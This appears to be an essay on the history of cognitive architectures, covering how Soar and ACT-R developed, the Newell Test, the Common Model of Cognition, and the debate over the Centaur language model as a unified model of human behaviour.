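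The spatial-visual system represents images and three-dimensional scenes. Laird's example of a task that requires it is working out which capital letters, such as A and M, are symmetrical about a vertical line. A robot can also use it to track a block that its arm is hiding from the camera.

Two other additions from 2008 did not become standard. One derived emotions from an agent's evaluation of its situation, and by 2022 it had run only in an experimental version. The other grouped perceptions into new categories, but in 2022 Laird still listed general learning of perceptual categories as missing.

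The warning from 1989 about interactions proved correct. Chunking, once Soar's only learning mechanism, had assumed that if a line of reasoning worked once, Soar could safely store it as a rule. Reinforcement learning sometimes makes random choices to explore, and Laird (2006), in *Extending Learning in Soar*, explained that chunking could then store a poor choice as a rule very early. He made chunking more conservative, and in version 9.6 it does not learn from decisions that rest on the numerical preferences used in reinforcement learning.

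### Dropped from Soar, but not refuted in people

Laird redesigned Soar mainly to build more capable agents, with human abilities as an inspiration. He had spent some twenty years trying to make a single rule memory work, so his decision is good evidence that such a memory is an awkward basis for a general agent. It does not show that a single rule memory is insufficient in principle, because data chunking did let Soar learn facts.

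Some patients with amnesia can learn new skills but cannot remember the practice sessions. This fits separate long-term memories better than the single one that Soar's designers hypothesized. The evidence is not conclusive, because a defender of the 1987 design could reply that learning facts takes extra steps in Soar, and that brain damage might disrupt those steps even if there is only one store.

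The newer Soar has had some success matching human data. In the Remote Associates Test, a person sees three words, such as "swiss", "cake" and "cottage", and must find a fourth that goes with all of them, here "cheese". Laird reported that the best Soar model accounted for 98% of the variation in how hard people found the problems. The model uses activation to search semantic memory, so the result supports activation as an account of recall, but it provides little evidence on whether facts and skills are stored separately.

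### The abilities missing in 1987

Laird and colleagues had listed several abilities that Soar lacked, including deliberate planning, learning new tasks, recovering from overly general chunks and acting in the outside world. They expected that most of these abilities would not require a major extension of the architecture.

Soar's design hypotheses were largely right for acting in an outside world. TacAir-Soar, which Laird and others developed from 1992, simulated military pilots. It was used in Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a training exercise. *Intelligent Agents for the Synthetic Battlefield* (1997) says the planners aimed to field several thousand simulated entities. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break. It made about 700 flights, coordinated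 with people and other simulated pilots, and accepted new orders in flight.

TacAir-Soar has grown to more than 8,000 rules, and as of 2022 it and a related helicopter system were the largest Soar systems built. The exercise preceded the redesign, so it shows that Soar's original decision-making could run a large application in real time. It did not test Soar as a theory of human psychology, because a simulated pilot can be believable enough for training without matching the timing and errors of real pilots.

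Planning has also become routine. By 2022 Soar could use remembered episodes and mental imagery, as well as rules, to predict what an operator would do.

Progress on bad chunks has been more limited. A 1995 system called IMPROV could detect when its expectations about an action conflicted with what it observed, and correct those expectations. More recently, Mazin Assanie rewrote chunking so that new rules would follow correctly from the reasoning behind them and be no more general than that reasoning justified. This reduces the need for recovery, but a new rule will still be wrong if the original reasoning was mistaken.

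The best example of learning new tasks is Rosie, an agent that Laird's group has developed since 2011. A person explains a task in restricted English, and Rosie learns the task's goals, legal actions and special terms, often from a single lesson. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, as well as delivery and patrol tasks for mobile robots. It learns little beyond this without close human guidance. It cannot form new abstract concepts by itself, so the 1987 complaint that Soar could not create its own representations still largely applies.

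In 2022 Laird rated Soar on 15 abilities, nine of them from Newell's 1990 book. He gave eight a "yes" and five a "partial", and gave a "no" to common-sense knowledge and a sense of self. He raised language from Newell's "no" to "partial", but lowered learning from "yes" to "partial". Laird was rating a system he develops, and he conceded that a harsher judge would give many of the abilities a "partial" at most. After 40 years of work, he felt that Soar still lacked essential elements, above all the ability to start from some innate knowledge and become competent at a broad range of tasks.

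### From modelling people to building agents

In 2022 Laird wrote that work on Soar had focused mainly on AI agents, though some researchers still used it to model people in detail. Bryan Stearns, for example, used it to reproduce human learning curves in arithmetic and text editing. The Soar project's website now describes the program as a tool for developing systems that behave intelligently, with no mention of psychology in that description. This is partly a return to the starting point, since the 1987 paper had set psychology aside. The psychological ambition for Soar peaked with Newell's 1990 book. Because the emphasis has since changed, much of Soar's later record cannot confirm or refute the book's claims about people.

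Soar's *Publications* page lists work from 2025 that applies Soar to underwater navigation, factory assistance, lane changes by autonomous vehicles and missions with several drones. Papers from 2026 are about checking Soar models mathematically and about agents whose operating constraints conflict.

Language models could supply the common-sense knowledge that Soar lacks. In the robot system of *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025), a Soar agent makes the decisions, while a language model is meant to translate between English and Soar's symbols and to provide general knowledge. The developers had so far done little to connect the model to this agent, though they had drawn knowledge from language models in other projects. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to turn ordinary language into Soar rules, which human programmers have usually written.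 Laird, Wray and colleagues have proposed making a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, part of Soar's own memory, where it would learn continually from the agent's experience.

*CogRec* (2025), a system that recommends products or other items to users, stays closest to the original design. When Soar reaches an impasse, it queries a language model for advice, and chunking stores the solution as a new rule. The likely weakness is that these rules may generalise too far. Chunking can trace Soar's own reasoning but not the facts the language model relied on, so a rule could omit a condition the advice depended on, and Soar would then apply the rule where the advice is wrong.

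## Rival architectures and the direction of the field

While Soar's developers concentrated on building agents, John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon developed ACT-R mainly as a theory of human cognition. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes modelling human behaviour as ACT-R's primary goal and a secondary goal for Soar. He also calls the two architectures the oldest and most widely used, so ACT-R probably became the main tool for modelling people, though he did not count published models.

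### A memory whose facts fade

ACT-R differs from the Soar of 1990 mainly in its separate declarative memory, which holds facts. Each fact has an activation, like those in Soar's later semantic memory, which determines how quickly and reliably ACT-R can retrieve it. The part that depends on past use is called base-level activation:

B = ln(Σ t^(−d)).

Here t is the time since each use of the fact, Σ sums the terms over all uses, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.5.

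Suppose someone used a fact once, 100 seconds ago. Since 100^(−0.5) is 0.1, B is ln(0.1), or −2.30. A second use 4 seconds ago adds 4^(−0.5), or 0.5, inside the logarithm, which raises B to ln(0.6), or −0.51. Retrieval time in ACT-R is proportional to e^(−A), where A is the total activation, so the second use makes retrieval six times faster if nothing else changes. After another 96 seconds without use, B falls to −1.76, which is still higher than −2.30 because the fact has been used twice.

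ACT-R also adds random noise to activation, so it sometimes fails to retrieve a weak fact or retrieves a stronger rival instead. This gives it an account of forgetting, which the Soar of 1990 lacked. It also meets Newell's demand for a memory that is limited but still lets a person function. Anderson argued that the longer ago people last used a fact, the less likely they are to need it. A memory that follows the activation formula therefore mostly loses facts the person is unlikely to need.

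ACT-R's working memory is also more restricted, with a fixed set of buffers that each hold one small bundle of information, and only one rule acts at a time. A model must often store intermediate results in declarative memory, where retrieval may fail. Laird acknowledges that Soar's unlimited working memory makes complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less likely to reproduce human short-term memory. He also reports that ACT-R must learn a rule several times before using it, whereas Soar uses a new rule at once. When his group tried to model human skill learning closely, they had to change Soar to require repetition too. This is good evidence for ACT-R's assumption, especially as it comes from Soar's lead developer.

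### The Newell Test

In 1980 and 1990, Newell listed criteria that a theory of the human mind should meet. Anderson and Christian Lebiere condensed them to twelve in 2003, suggested how to judge each one, and called the result the Newell Test. They applied it to ACT-R and to "classical connectionism", meaning the relatively simple neural networks that David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others popularized in the 1980s.

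| Criterion | Question to ask of the theory | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it compute almost anything, with human-like failures? | Mixed | Better |
| Real time | Can it respond as fast as people? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Does its behaviour work in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does it perform as its knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
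| Robustness | Can it cope with a changing environment? | Mixed | Better |
| Combining knowledge | Can it draw inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Language | Could it take a language test? | Better | Worse |
| Self-awareness | Does it explain what consciousness does? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Does it cover the varieties of human learning? | Better | Better |
| Development | Does it explain how children's abilities grow? | Better | Worse |
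| Evolution | Does it relate to how the mind evolved? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts correspond to brain processes? | Best | Worse |

Anderson and Lebiere graded each theory's record on a criterion relative to its own record on the others, and gave both theories the same number of each grade, so the grades are not a comparison of the two theories. They chose this scheme because they were grading their own theory and did not think they could credibly compare it with a rival.

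ACT-R did best on real-time performance because every step in a model has a stated duration. Students in ACT-R classes had built models that predicted response times without adjusting settings to fit the data. Connectionists had no consistent way to convert their networks' processing into milliseconds. But they had a developed account of language and of how children learn, while work on these subjects in ACT-R was patchy. They also started from an idea of how the brain computes, whereas researchers had only begun to match ACT-R's parts to brain regions.

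The test was most useful as a list of work still to be done. Some of its criteria were too vague to measure, and Anderson and Lebiere admitted that their judgements on development and evolution were largely subjective.

### Theory or programming language?

Prasad Tadepalli, one of the commentators on the Newell Test, objected that cognitive architectures are not theories. He compared them to programming languages, in which people can write an unlimited variety of models, and argued that a good model does not confirm the architecture, just as a good algorithm does not confirm the language it is written in.

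His example was a model by Niels Taatgen and Anderson of how children learn the English past tense. At first the model either recalls a verb's past tense or copies the pattern of another verb, such as "live" and "lived". With practice, the copying turns into a general rule. The model then overuses the rule, as children do when they say "breaked", until its memories of the irregular forms are strong enough to compete. This explains why irregular verbs tend to be common, since rare forms never gain enough activation. Tadepalli replied that any system learning from untidy data needs more examples to learn an exception, so the result may owe little to ACT-R.

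Anderson and Lebiere answered the general charge by listing things that ACT-R cannot do. Like people, it cannot respond to something it sees by pressing a button in under 100 milliseconds, do an addition and a multiplication together as fast as it can do either alone, or remember a long list of digits presented at one per second without special memory techniques. In defence of the past-tense model, they said that it matched several facts that most rival models missed. For instance, it learned without anyone correcting its mistakes.

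The list of limits is a good answer, because evidence that people regularly exceed them would refute part of ACT-R. The defence of the past-tense model is weaker, because it shows that the model is good but not how much of its success comes from the architecture. To find out, researchers could build the same two strategies into a different architecture and see whether the results change. Richard Young, another commentator, proposed the related principle that an architecture deserves credit only to the extent that the modeller has let it determine the behaviour. Anderson and Lebiere welcomed the idea but noted that he had not yet defined it precisely.

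### Many architectures and a common core

Newell had wanted several candidate theories, and the field produced far more. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, put the total at around 300. They examined 84 that had at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. They classed 49 of these as active, using a lenient test that required only one publication or website update within a year. Most new architectures before the early 1990s were symbolic, like the early Soar, while most since 2000 have combined symbols with numerical or neural methods. Kotseruba and Tsotsos still found persistent disagreement about goals, structure and operation. Much of this variety did not produce the competition Newell had in mind, because many of the projects were never meant to explain the same human data.

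Rosenbloom started again with an architecture called Sigma, which is based on factor graphs. These break a large calculation into small linked parts that exchange messages. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), the messages in Sigma carry both probabilities and symbolic constraints, and Sigma bases its decisions on the resulting beliefs. This addresses Suppes's complaint about the small role of probability in Soar.

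At the same time, the leading architectures grew more alike. In 2017 Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom published an outline of what Soar, ACT-R and Sigma had in common, now known as the Common Model of Cognition. In the model, working memory is linked to perception, movement, a memory for skills and a memory for facts. The mind selects one action at a time, in a cycle of about 50 milliseconds. Planning and language have no modules of their own and must arise from many such cycles.

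The Common Model is real progress towards a shared theory, but the agreement between Soar, ACT-R and Sigma is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been developed independently. Soar's developers took activation from ACT-R, and Rosenbloom had worked on Soar before Sigma. The model is also an outline that leaves important questions open. Laird considers the organisation of working memory perhaps the most fundamental difference between Soar and ACT-R, and says that nobody can automatically convert a program from one to the other.

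Another open question is how people represent concepts. Someone might recognise a dog by comparing it with an average dog, called a prototype, or with particular dogs they remember, called exemplars. Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017), in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, pointed out that ACT-R lets the modeller choose the method, whereas people seem to use both. They added that Soar did not specify how the two kinds of knowledge interact.

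At a 2015 symposium on Newell's vision, held at a cognitive modelling conference, the speakers disagreed about how much the field had achieved. Gunzelmann saw progress in the number and scope of the theories but thought they fell well short of what Newell wanted. Perception, language and emotion remained poorly understood, and most models left out hunger, fatigue, anger and distraction. He also complained that researchers increasingly used unified theories to explain isolated phenomena, the habit Newell had hoped to end.

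Rosenbloom wanted more ambitious single systems, extending from biology to social behaviour. Salvucci presented recent attempts at "one program for many tasks", the remedy he thought the field had neglected. Iris van Rooij recommended more work on what the mind computes, as distinct from the mechanisms that carry it out. Marieke van Vugt, who described herself as a relative outsider, said that few researchers had adopted unified theories, and she shared the worry that nobody could falsify them. Her remark about adoption was an impression rather than a count, but even that much doubt is surprising at a conference that grew out of research in Newell's tradition.

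### Did psychologists stop playing twenty questions?

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) write in *Not Even Wrong* that cognitive scientists still tend to study one part of behaviour or work at one level of explanation. They add that the phenomena Newell discussed in 1973 seem completely different from those in a recent book on probabilistic models of the mind. They regard this change as a sign of productive research, but it could equally support Newell's fear that psychologists drop questions without settling them.

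The dispute over prototypes and exemplars is a good example of what Newell described. Bennett and Gobet (2025) trace it through decades of research in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*. Exemplar theories gained the upper hand, particularly in experiments with hard-to-learn artificial categories. Then a 2020 study collected more than 500,000 judgements about 10,000 natural images, and the advantage disappeared. The earlier answer had depended on the kind of object experimenters used. Bennett and Gobet note that most of these models were fitted to averages over participants, despite Newell's warning. Their own model, CogAct, uses one chunking mechanism to learn categories in chess, literature and music, and they test it against the judgements of individuals. It follows Newell's advice well, but so far it covers only concept learning.

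Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues proposed a different remedy in *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (2022). They argued that separate experiments are hard to combine because they differ in many ways that nobody records or varies systematically. They recommended that researchers first map the space of possible experiments on a question, then run a large sample from it. For example, a team studying whether groups outperform individuals could vary group size, the kind of task and the time allowed in one project. A theory would then have to predict the results of untried combinations.

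This proposal starts from Newell's diagnosis but unifies the data first, instead of the mechanisms. It would quickly expose findings that hold only under narrow conditions, such as the exemplar advantage. But a purely statistical model could pass the prediction test, so the method would not by itself produce the kind of theory Newell wanted.

### Centaur: prediction across 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, took the statistical approach much further, and cited Newell's call for unified theories as their starting point. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in English and further trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion adjustable parameters, to predict what each participant did next. The data included about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants.

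The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for cognitive models designed for particular tasks and 56% for Llama without the extra training. These percentages are converted from logarithmic scores. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

The tests on altered tasks are more impressive. In one, people chose repeatedly among three options with uncertain rewards, whereas the closest tasks in the training data had two options. Centaur gave people's choices a typical probability of 66%, compared with 38% for the specialised model. It also improved on Llama in logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data. No cognitive architecture has a published result on these experiments that is comparable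 in breadth of prediction.

Orr and colleagues replied that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition, towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". They argued that it has no mechanisms that anyone can state in psychological terms and that it could learn almost any regular pattern, including ones that people never show. For example, it could learn from invented data that memories become easier to recall over time, a pattern that ACT-R's formula rules out.

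Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur on a set of economic games, where it predicted the choices of human players with 64% accuracy but those of an artificial player with only 35%, much as people did in the original study. This is evidence that Centaur learned something specific to people from human data, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about what the same method could learn from other data.

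The two groups also disagreed about the Newell Test. Binz and colleagues held that Centaur was the first model to meet most of the criteria. Orr and colleagues correctly objected that it stops learning once its training ends and does not specify how long a mental step takes. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helps predict how long people take to make it, but Binz and colleagues had to fit a separate statistical formula to convert uncertainty into time.

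Lebiere and several of the other critics work on cognitive architectures, so they have a stake in the dispute. Their main charge closely resembles Tadepalli's earlier charge against architectures, that a system able to reproduce almost anything explains very little. ACT-R is easier to defend against this charge because it specifies particular times and memory limits. The critics also complained that the comparison had left out models built in architectures. They could help settle that point by running ACT-R on the same experiments, with the same settings throughout.

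A later critique, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), argues that matching human responses cannot show that a system thinks as people do, since different processes can produce the same responses. This is correct and applies to every model in this history, including Soar's model of the practice curve. Modellers can reduce the problem by also matching response times, errors and eye movements, as Orr and colleagues wanted. Meanwhile, the approach is spreading. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes models trained on the same data with as few as 135 million parameters.

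### Doing the tasks and explaining the people

By 2026 one neural-network model could hold a conversation, write software and solve advanced mathematical problems from instructions in ordinary language. In performance, this comes closer to "one program for many tasks" than any cognitive architecture has. However, Newell meant his remedy to produce a theory of people, which must also reproduce their limits. A language model can work with a very long text all at once, which Orr and colleagues compare to an unlimited external working memory. Critics had faulted Soar for much the same lack of limits.

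Performance still matters to psychology. Anderson and Lebiere argued that a theory of human chess should at least be able to play chess, and by that standard the architectures have long been weak on language. Neural networks have learned to produce fluent language from examples, without a programmer writing the rules, but their success does not establish whether children learn language in a similar way.

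Models like Centaur may also help people to find theories. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025) includes a study of how people choose between two products rated by several experts. The researchers started with an explanation generated by another language model, that people switch between two simple rules, counting the favourable ratings and trusting the best expert. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this explanation did not. In some of them, people had picked the product with fewer favourable ratings because a better expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the switch with a weighted average of the two rules. The new model predicted choices as well as Centaur did, and a person could understand it. But it covered only one task, and Newell thought psychology already had too many theories of that kind.
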